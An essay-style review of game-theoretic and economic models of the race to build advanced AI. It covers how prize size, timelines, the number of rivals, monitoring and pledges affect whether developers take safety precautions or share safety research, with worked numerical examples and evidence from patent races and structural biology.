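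A round has no fixed length in months or years, so it helps to compare the prize with the market's income. At the crossover, the market produces about 87,000 over the whole race, or 8.7 times the prize. If the prize were worth two years of the market's income, the race would have to last about 17 years before safe conduct had the advantage, and if it were worth twenty years of income, about 174 years. A developer that expects the winner to gain something vastly more valuable than today's AI market is therefore in the early regime on any timeline it is likely to consider plausible.

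The result also depends on the assumption that a disaster wipes out a company's past income. If a disaster destroyed only the prize, unsafe companies would keep their higher earnings from every round and would have the advantage however long the race was. Real companies can't lose money they have already paid out in salaries and dividends. But an early disaster would cost a company the income it still expected to earn, which would be greater in a longer race. This possibility makes the effect more plausible, though the model does not include it.

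### What conditional players add

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* attributes much of the safety in a long race to reciprocity. It concludes that when the finish is distant, reciprocating safe conduct is enough to sustain safety even where monitoring is hard. How strongly the model supports this conclusion depends on one entry in its payoff matrix.

A conditionally safe company that meets an always-unsafe one is unsafe in every round after the first, but the matrix in *To regulate or not* applies no disaster risk to the conditional company's payoff. With this matrix and the same values as before, conditional safety becomes risk-dominant over always-unsafe at about 2,900 rounds. If the conditional company runs the same risk as any other unsafe company, the threshold is about 19,000 rounds.

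The preprint's description of the risk supports the higher threshold, because it ties disaster to how often a company skips precautions. A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), supports the lower one, because it ties the risk to the precautions that the winning team ignored, and a conditional company always loses to an always-unsafe one. So the lower threshold holds if only the winner can cause a disaster; otherwise, the higher one holds.

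The choice greatly affects how much reciprocity helps. With the threshold at 2,900 rounds, conditional players make safety viable in a race about an eighth as long as unconditional safety needs, but with it at 19,000 they shorten the required race by little more than a tenth. The higher threshold seems the better guide, because a company can plausibly cause a disaster with a model that is not the best in the world. In that case, a long race helps mostly because each company fears losing its own income, and reciprocity adds little.

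### Where the model favours more risk

For part of the late regime, Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage companies to take more risks and promote "speedy innovation", in part by monitoring less. With a detection chance of 0.1, companies would earn more on average if all were unsafe whenever the disaster risk is below 0.495. But conditional safety beats always-unsafe at any risk above about 0.25, so between these two risk levels the population settles on safe conduct although unsafe conduct would pay better. At a risk of 0.4, for example, two safe companies earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones average 1.19.

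"Social welfare" in this calculation means the average payoff of the racing companies, and leaves out users, bystanders and everyone else a disaster might hurt. In the same example, if a disaster harmed outsiders by an average of 0.47 per company per round, that would cancel the gain from being unsafe. That harm is less than half of what a safe company earns.

The recommendation also depends on the assumption that conditional companies run no disaster risk when they are unsafe. If they do run that risk, their threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.495, exactly the point at which universal safety starts to pay better, so the conflict disappears at this level of detection. The preprint finds the same shift when one company's disaster also destroys its rival's earnings, because a conditional company then loses its income either way.

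Stronger monitoring creates a second version of the conflict, even without conditional players. At a detection chance of 0.5, always-safe is risk-dominant at every level of disaster risk, although the companies would earn more if all of them acted unsafely whenever that risk is below a third. A safe company gains so much when unsafe rivals are caught that safety spreads even where it lowers average earnings. This is over-cautious from the companies' point of view but may be good for the public.

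### More than two developers

The preprint extends the race to *N* companies. In a short race, a safe company now gets a share of the prize only if every other company is safe too, since a single unsafe one will finish first. The risk at which universal safety pays better stays at 1 − 1/*s*, but the risk at which safe conduct spreads becomes

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*),

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for two companies, 0.88 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. With ten companies, then, safety spreads by itself only if carelessness is almost certain to end in disaster.

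In a long race, extra rivals make safety less profitable because they divide the income. Suppose the market is worth 6 per round, precautions cost each company 1, and the detection chance is 0.1. Two safe companies earn 2 each, but five earn only 0.2 each, while five unsafe ones would earn 1.08 each before disasters. The risk above which universal safety pays better therefore rises from 0.26 with two companies to 0.81 with five. Safety doesn't necessarily become rarer, though, because conditional safety still spreads at risks above about 0.13 with two companies and 0.16 with five, if conditional companies escape the disaster risk as they do in the preprint.

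These figures assume that the market stays the same size however many companies share it, and that each company pays the full cost of its own precautions. If new companies brought in new customers or could use each other's safety work, the squeeze would be weaker.

### Pledges in a short race

In a 2021 paper, Han and colleagues looked for a remedy for unsafe conduct when the finish is near. In their model, two companies can pledge before the race to act safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. Some companies pledge and keep their word, and some of these also punish a partner that cheats. Others pledge and then cheat. The rest don't pledge, and are openly either safe or unsafe. A company that is willing to pledge acts unsafely if the other company won't pledge.

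Punishment reduces the cheat's speed, usually by 1. With *s* = 1.5, a punished cheat slows to 0.5, half the speed of a safe company. The punisher also slows down, but in the more favourable case it slows by only 0.3, to 0.7, and stays faster than the cheat. This penalty can change a short race because it makes the cheat lose its place in the race, which losing a round of income would not do.

In races of 100 rounds, the dominant strategy was to act unsafely without a pledge when the risk of disaster was low, to pledge and punish cheats when it was intermediate, and to act safely without a pledge when it was high. When Han and colleagues instead had companies punish all unsafe conduct, whether or not the offender had pledged, a strong penalty that set the punisher back only a little also suppressed risk-taking at low risk, where taking risks would have raised the companies' average payoff.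 When punishing set the punisher back as much as the cheat, pledges still made unsafe conduct rarer over much of the range in which safety was collectively better, though some cheats survived. The results were similar when an outside institution punished offenders.

Pledges that work this well might let developers behave safely without a long timeline, but only if a partner notices cheating within a round and the penalty cuts the cheat's speed by two-thirds. Few companies could slow a competitor that much. The paper suggests damaging the cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts, and a regulator with power over releases might be able to do more. The paper studied only short races, so it leaves open whether pledges are easier to keep when the finish is further off.

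### Developers that plan

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that this approach assumes a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers instead of modelling the actors' strategic choices. They argue that new technologies always carry some risk and that one developer's failure harms the others. The preprint partly addresses the point about harm with a version in which a disaster at an unsafe company can hurt its rival. This change hardly affects the results in short races, but it makes unsafe conduct more common in long ones because being safe protects a company less.

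The objection about choice is more serious, because imitation makes sense when companies can observe many races and copy whoever did well, but developers will go through the race to advanced AI only once. The result can still hold if developers plan instead of imitating. Suppose two developers know all the payoffs in the worked example and each must commit to being safe or unsafe for the whole race. Whatever the other does, each does better by being unsafe if the race is shorter than about 7,400 rounds and by being safe if it is longer than 62,500. In between, each does better by matching the other. At 10,000 rounds, a developer should choose safety only if it is at least 87.5 percent confident that its rival will, but at 21,700 rounds, 50 percent is enough.

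So a longer race favours safety among planners too, at least in this simple version of the model. Trust decides the outcome only in races of intermediate length. In the longest races, a developer would take precautions out of self-interest alone.

Real planners could also change course during the race. No strategy in the model depends on how many rounds are left, so the model can compare long races with short ones but cannot show whether a developer grows less careful as the finish approaches. Fudenberg and Koh let their firms adjust throughout. In one pattern they study, two equally advanced firms both pause while their capabilities are only moderately ahead of safety, and both race once that gap is too wide.

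The companies in Han's model also have no beliefs about when the race will end. *W* is the true length of the race, and it affects conduct only through payoffs, because companies tend to copy conduct that has higher payoffs. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* nonetheless warns that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, similarly says that the race itself can become real because people believe in it. Both claims are plausible, but the model can't support them because it doesn't represent how developers form and act on expectations.

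### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company against one rival. The payoffs per round were those of the model with *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5 and no detection. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The winner received a prize of 100, nearly three times what the whole market would produce in nine rounds, so the experiment is well inside the early regime.

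The maximum disaster risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the researchers' reduced version of the model, unsafe opening moves are the equilibrium at 10 and 60 percent, and conditional safety is the only equilibrium at 90 percent. Contrary to two predictions the researchers had registered in advance, participants did not behave significantly differently at 60 and 90 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. Many chose unsafe development even at 90 percent.

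The rival's previous move did predict unsafe choices. When a participant had just played safe and the two were level, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who were behind were also more inclined to take risks. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and the researchers caution against treating them as causal. The findings still suggest that the model should include conditional strategies.

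The evolutionary model could reproduce the overall pattern, but only with very weak imitation and a good deal of random behaviour, which means its players responded very little to differences in payoffs. This is a reason to distrust exact boundaries, such as 0.78, as forecasts of behaviour.

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the expected length of the race the same, so they did not test the effect of a distant finish. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) did not test it either. It had frontier language models play the same game and extended the game to larger groups, but kept the nine-round horizon. The model's main claim about timelines is therefore still based on theory.

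### From safe conduct to sharing

In the model, a developer can take precautions or skip them, but it can't give a safety method to its rival. The results are therefore about each developer's own conduct. They apply to sharing only if the conditions that let a developer be careful also make it more willing to help others be careful, and there are reasons in the model both for and against expecting that.

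A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and none against an unsafe one, so it would gain by giving the rival anything that persuaded it to be safe. But it also takes the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught, so it would have a reason to withhold a warning that only helped the rival avoid being caught.

If developers did share safety research, safe conduct could be favoured in much shorter races. Suppose sharing halved the cost of precautions for both companies, from 1 to 0.5, and the rest of the worked example stayed the same. Always-safe would then become risk-dominant at about 3,400 rounds, less than a sixth of the 21,700 needed without sharing.

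Sharing would help much less when the finish is near. Suppose a shared tool made precautions so quick that an unsafe company's speed fell from 1.5 to 1.1 times that of a safe one. In a short race between two companies, the disaster risk needed for safe conduct to spread would drop only from 0.78 to 0.70, because even a small lead wins the whole prize.

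## Winner-take-all prizes and the number of rivals

In the short race just described, safe conduct would have spread more easily if the runner-up had kept a substantial part of the prize, even if the race had been just as short. The size of the prize is separate from the time until somebody wins it, so a developer can expect an enormous prize in fifteen years or a modest one next spring.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how the winner's portion of the industry's value affects research and the chance of catastrophe. In its baseline, half of the value at the finish goes to the winner alone, three racing developers put half their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the winner's portion falls to a quarter and nothing else changes, the developers cut research to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe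 drops to 49 percent. If it rises to three-quarters, they put everything except their safety budget into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

Time matters in this model too. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months and a head start counts for as much as before, the developers race harder than in the baseline. The paper also models a 36-month takeoff, but it resets the strength of the contest so that developers still put half their computing power into research, so that case can't show whether extra time would make them race less.

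The prize may also explain less of the hurry than the earlier figure of nine-tenths suggests. If developers already took into account all the danger that their own speed adds, removing the contest for the prize would close only 39 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. The two figures average 65 percent, and that average falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

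### A race without a clock

The best-known model of a winner-take-all prize, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), does not include time. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

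A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore works like the gap between first and second prize. The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If μ is large, skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

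Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. In return it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

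| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity helps a good deal. With five teams, the three figures fall to 20, 44 and 45 percent.

Extra teams raise the danger in all three columns, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

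Sharing can lead developers to take more risks by showing them where they stand in the race. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival takes risks too. If two developers test each other's models, they may come to trust each other more, which lowers *e*, but they also learn how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust by sharing technologies and merging projects, and they acknowledge that secrecy hinders trust. A developer that shares a safety method but not its latest model would reveal less about its position, so the problem is greater for joint testing than for published methods.

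Each team in the model chooses only once, so no team can wait, learn or retaliate. An expected timeline could matter only by changing *n*, *e* or μ. But Armstrong and colleagues remark that in a race that takes some time, teams would cut their precautions slightly, see rivals do the same, and cut again until they reached the equilibrium. On that account, a longer race gives teams more time to reduce their precautions.

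### Why an extra rival moves money from safety to speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

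A much simpler invented example shows why. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 and a disaster costs every developer 100, whoever causes it. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of causing a disaster equals the fraction of its own budget that it spent on speed. When each developer chooses its best split given what the others do, the results are:

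| Developers | Spent on speed | Each one's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

With two developers, each already expects to win half the time, so recklessness endangers a prize it is quite likely to win anyway. With five, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being reckless and more to gain, because its rivals hold the other four-fifths of the chance.

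In the last row, all five developers expect to lose by racing, but none would gain by dropping out. A developer that did would still suffer if one of the other four caused a disaster, and its expected payoff would be −27. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below that size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, presents this as an explanation of why AI executives warn of disaster but press ahead, and why they ask for rules that would bind both their rivals and themselves.

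In the model, more money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With few firms, more resources can make the race safer because each firm can do safety work alongside development. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda prefers limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, partly by making private firms more cautious, though it would add one more competitor.

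One firm can help by convincingly committing to a slower and safer path, since its competitors should then slow down too, though how much is open to dispute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one of three developers cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent. This brings 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. For small acts of restraint, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer would own without winning, where *N* is the number of developers, and they speed up if it is smaller. Any prize is enough with two developers, but it must be more than 3 times as large with three and more than 15 times with five.

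The same paper puts numbers on entry:

| Developers | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that a new developer reduces each developer's share of the danger but does not increase the total at a given speed. If each new developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, every developer may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case the paper calculates.

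### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

It seems natural that a big enough danger would make rivals hold back whatever the prize. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players can each deploy AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

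leader: (1 − *S*) × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

follower: *S* × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels, and leading is better once

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*) × π].

The value of AGI above which a player would rather lead than follow does not depend on *D*. In a winner-take-all race (*S* = 0) with *I* = 10, π = 0.8 and *D* = 100, that threshold is 12.5. Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if AGI is worth more than 37.5, and for the two players together only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by coming second. If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower boundary stays at 12.5 and the upper one moves to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region.

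The algebra is right, but the follower's payoff depends on a strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same level of safety. Holding back then changes only who gets the prize. If holding back led to a later and safer deployment, the catastrophe term would no longer cancel. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to keep accelerating.

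*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result by letting each firm respond to the other. Two firms decide when to stop development permanently, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, because beyond that point either firm can stop and expect its rival to want to stop too. The limit is higher when the contest is closer to winner-take-all. In one example, it is a technology level of about 1.0 when the firms split the market evenly regardless of who is ahead, and it rises to 3.5 and then 5.5 as the leader's share becomes more sensitive to its lead. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, each can keep racing until disaster because the other does. Whether shared danger restrains firms therefore depends on how quickly they can see and respond to each other's restraint, which also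 determined whether sharing could last in the repeated game.

In Tan's model, players have some reasons to share safety research even in a winner-take-all race. With *D* at 100, a finding that raised π from 0.8 to 0.95 for both players would shrink the suicide region from 25 units wide to about 5. Sharing could also weaken the "saviour premium", Tan's term for the extra reason a player has to go first when it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The premium equals *D* times the difference in safety. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the premium in this example is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy at any positive value. Giving the rival its safety methods could remove that motive, provided the player believed that the rival would use them.

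Tan proposes two remedies that directly change the payoffs. One is to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40 percent would raise the threshold for deploying to 62.5, the level the two players would choose together. The other is to make the leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to close the gap completely, which Tan concedes nobody could pay, but smaller sums would still help.

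The effect of reliable monitoring depends on how much time remains. While each player can see that the other is far from being able to deploy, the leader has time to be careful. Near the end, a player that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. A longer race would extend the careful period, but it would not prevent the rush at the end unless the players had also agreed to share the prize.

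### When both sides prefer restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, work out when the danger is large enough to change the game. Their players are two countries, each of which chooses normal or accelerated development. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

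*G* = (0.5 − *x*) × (first prize − second prize).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is greater than *c* and a coordination game if *G* is smaller. In the coordination game, each country prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. Suppose first prize is 100, second prize is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that *G* is 16. Two cautious countries expect 60 each. With *c* = 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, so each has a reason to abandon caution. With *c* = 25, it expects 51, so neither has a reason to accelerate first. But two countries that are already accelerating would continue, because slowing down alone would reduce a country's expected payoff from 35 to 19.

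Raising the second prize has the same effect as lowering the first. If second place were worth 60, *G* would be 8 and even the smaller danger would be enough. *G* also depends on beliefs about the prize, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would put it lower than supporters of racing do. They add that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Abraham and colleagues then add time. In each round AGI arrives with a fixed probability, which is the hazard rate *h*, and until then the countries earn income from ordinary progress. Let *m* be how much more a country earns per round when both are cautious than when it accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is stable when

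*h*/(1 − *h*) × (*G* − *c*) < *m*.

As the finish moves further away, the left side shrinks towards zero. The effect on cooperation depends on whether *G* or *c* is larger. The table uses quarterly rounds and the numbers above.

| Expected timeline | Prize outweighs danger (*c* = 10) | Danger outweighs prize (*c* = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Caution must earn at least 2 more per quarter | Caution holds even if it earns up to 3 less |
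| 3 years | Caution must earn at least 0.55 more | Caution holds only if it earns no more than 0.82 less |

A longer timeline thus makes restraint easier when the countries are mainly concerned with the prize. It makes restraint harder when they are mainly concerned with the danger, because they hold back out of fear of what acceleration would do at the end of the race, and that fear is weaker when the end is further away. Either of the opposite expectations about timelines can be right, depending on the sizes of the prize and the danger.

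The condition for caution changes if both countries retaliate by following the grim strategy. They then stay cautious if the finish is distant enough and two cautious countries earn more per round than two accelerating ones. The earnings requirement may not hold for AI developers, whose revenue could well grow faster if they all hurry.

The RAND model is about the pace of development, and sharing safety research could lead the cautious countries in it to accelerate. Suppose shared safety methods cut *c* from 25 to 10. Two cautious countries that had expected 60 each would now face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would accelerate and get 50. Two countries that were already accelerating would gain, going from 35 each to 50. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a milder version of this effect. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe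 would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Sharing therefore still makes the race safer in that model, but across the cases with more productive safety research, the extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

### Evidence from structural biology

These results are theoretical, and nobody can test them by rerunning the AI race with a smaller prize. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how racing affects the quality of research in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive gives each structure objective quality scores, which researchers can use to compare careful work with hurried work.

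In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature. More time improves the result but raises the risk that somebody else publishes first. The projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors, so they should also be the most rushed. In the archive data, as the model predicts, structures with more potential at the outset drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving these low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

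Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. Among them, the links between a protein's potential and the speed and quality of the work were weaker. This supports racing as the cause, because if important proteins were simply harder to work on, both groups would have been affected.

The prize in these races is far from winner-take-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. A modest advantage for the winner seems to be enough to make people hurry. But biologists had less reason to hold back than AI developers do, because a poor protein structure doesn't endanger rivals and an unsafe AI system might. And because valuable projects also drew more rivals, the main finding doesn't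 show how much of the damage came from the prize and how much from the number of rivals.

### A longer timeline gives rivals time to enter

If valuable projects attract competitors, a longer AI race may attract more developers before it ends, which complicates the claim that distant finishes favour cooperation. A later finish spreads the final prize over more years of ordinary income, as in Han's model, but it also gives new companies time to raise money, hire staff and catch up.

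An invented example shows how more rivals can offset the effect of a longer timeline. Suppose the final prize is worth ten years of the whole market's income, the developers split that income equally until one of them wins the prize, and a catastrophe would wipe out both the income and the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer's reward for gaining a month depends on the prize's share of everything at stake, multiplied by the chance that another developer would otherwise win it. With two developers and two years to go, this product is 10/12 × 1/2, or 0.42. With ten years to go, it falls to 10/20 × 1/2, or 0.25. If three more developers also enter, it rises to 10/20 × 4/5, or 0.40, and a sixth developer would bring it back to 0.42.

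New entrants can't always offset the effect of a longer timeline. With two developers, the chance that somebody else would win starts at a half, and newcomers can only push it towards one, so they can at most double it. If the prize were worth only two years of the market's income, the figure would fall from 0.25 to 0.08 over the same period, and no number of entrants could raise it above 0.17.

This calculation assumes that each newcomer adds its own danger. If newcomers instead split a fixed total danger among more developers, each developer has less reason to care about its share, and a single entrant would more than cancel the effect of the eight extra years. The first assumption seems more accurate for a company that trains its own frontier models. In that case, though, the total danger may grow even while each developer feels less pressure to hurry.

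However, more time does not necessarily bring more rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also produce too little entry, because a firm may wait and learn from what happens to those that deploy first. In the paper's model, first-mover advantages can cause premature deployment, which becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

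Newcomers also make a sharing agreement harder to start. In the earlier example of quarterly exchanges, lengthening the timeline from one year to three reduced the needed probability that a developer's one rival was a conditional cooperator from 60 percent to about 14. If there are instead four rivals, the payoffs stay the same, and the agreement collapses when any rival withholds findings, then the probability that all four are conditional cooperators must be about 14 percent. Each must therefore be about 61 percent likely to be one, assuming their intentions are independent, so adding three rivals almost exactly offsets the benefit of the two extra years. Developers could avoid much of this problem by exchanging findings in pairs, or by excluding any company that stopped contributing, so that one company's withholding would not end every exchange.

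## Leaders, followers and distance to the finish

That calculation assumed that the developers were all level. In practice one is usually ahead, and the others can roughly judge its lead from the models it releases. Economists study this situation with models of multi-stage patent races, in which firms must complete several steps to win a patent and can see how many steps their rivals have left. The distance to the finish and the gap between rivals are separate variables in these models, and both affect whether firms will share.

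### Racing hardest when level

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that each choose to take no steps, one step or two in every period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm with no rival would go slowly. Each firm learns the other's choice only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

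Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps in the same period cost 3. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Steps left | Leader | Follower | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (level) | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 4 each |
| 1 and 2 | Takes two steps 70% of the time, otherwise one | Gives up 80% of the time, otherwise takes two steps | 17 and 0 |
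| 4 and 6 | Takes one step | Gives up | 16 and 0 |

Firms that are level race at full speed because whichever slowed down would fall behind and probably lose everything. A follower two steps behind can't catch up in one period if the leader keeps moving, so it quits and the leader slows down. Together, the level firms expect to keep only 8 of the 20, while a leader whose follower has quit keeps 16.

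If the prize doubles to 40, firms that are level race at full speed from twelve steps away instead of six. Once one firm is two steps ahead, a larger prize has no effect. The lead needed to make a follower quit also depends on how quickly the leader sees what the follower is doing, and halving that delay halves the lead needed. Developers that test each other's models would learn of each other's progress sooner, which helps to sustain a bargain but, in this model, also makes a small lead more decisive.

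A follower has more reason to continue if it can take the lead by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a race in which each firm must first make a preliminary discovery, whose timing it can't predict. A firm with less experience may make that discovery first and drive the other out. Harris and Vickers model a race with uncertain progress in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), and find that leaders try harder than followers and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

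### How people race in the laboratory

Experiments support only part of this pattern. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not become a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so rivalry may not explain the increase.

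Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory. They had 94 people run 470 races in a version of the step race where both players gained an extra step whenever both invested. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort in the long races was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. The order was the same in the short races. In theory, a follower two steps behind quits, but many of these followers kept going. A developer's rival could therefore keep competing long after the developer expects it to give up.

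The players also stood to lose more by racing when the finish was further away. In theory, two players who start level in the long race earn 10.4 between them out of a possible 16.8, so they lose 6.4 by racing. In the short race they earn 15.2 out of a possible 18.4, so they lose 3.2. In practice, the players also wasted significantly more in the long races. Level rivals therefore have more to gain from agreeing not to race when the finish is far away, if they can keep the agreement.

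### Sharing a result halfway through

In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985; published in the *Economic Journal* in 1987), Grossman and Shapiro asked when a leader would do better to share a result with its follower. Their race has two stages of equal difficulty. A firm that has finished the first stage can license its result to a rival that hasn't, and both then work on the second.

Let *L* and *F* be what the leader and follower expect to earn without a license, and *E* what each expects once both are in the second stage. A license raises their joint profit if

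2*E* > *L* + *F*.

A license to use the leader's work saves the follower from repeating it and lets a second laboratory work on the final stage. But it also ensures that both firms are in that stage, which is when they compete hardest.

The table shows calculations for three invented cases. The prize is 100, and a firm that wants a success rate of *p* per year must spend 100*p*² a year plus a fixed cost.

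| Fixed cost per year | Discount rate | Leader and follower without a license | Each firm with a license, before any fee | Change in joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44.5 and 1.5 | 26.7 | +7.3 |
| 5 | 10% | 40.0 and 0 (follower quits) | 21.3 | +2.5 |
| 5 | 2% | 50.9 and 0 (follower quits) | 23.8 | −3.4 |

In the first case, the leader loses about 18 by sharing and the follower gains about 25, so the leader won't share for free, but they can agree on a fee between those amounts. In the third case, no fee would make sharing worthwhile, because the follower would leave without it and the leader is patient enough to finish alone.

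Patience therefore makes firms less likely to share here, whereas it made them more likely to share in the repeated game. In these equations, a constant chance that an outsider wins first has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Suppose the two firms in the third case learn that an outsider has an 8 percent chance each year of beating them both. Their effective discount rate rises from 2 to 10 percent, and a license becomes profitable. Two developers might then pool results because they think the race could end soon, provided they fear losing it to someone else.

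Sharing a result of this kind also shortens the race. In the first case, the finish is on average 2.9 years away without a license and 1.4 years away with one, because the follower skips a stage and both firms then speed up. A safety finding doesn't necessarily bring the rival closer to the finish, so the leader gives up less by sharing it. But a follower that cares only about winning should also be willing to pay less for it.

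The firms could instead run the first stage together and compete in the second. Grossman and Shapiro find that such a joint venture is better for the firms than licensing whenever they would have agreed to a license, since it also ends the rivalry in the first stage. In their simulations, the venture lowered joint profit in some cases with large fixed costs or a small prize, because it kept a competitor that would otherwise have quit after losing the first stage.

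Erkal and Minehart (2014), in *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, examined how the incentive to license changes over a longer project. In their model, firms generally become less likely to share as they approach the product market. The pattern can reverse if two competing firms would earn little in that market, or if one is better at research than the other.

### Partners that split up near the end

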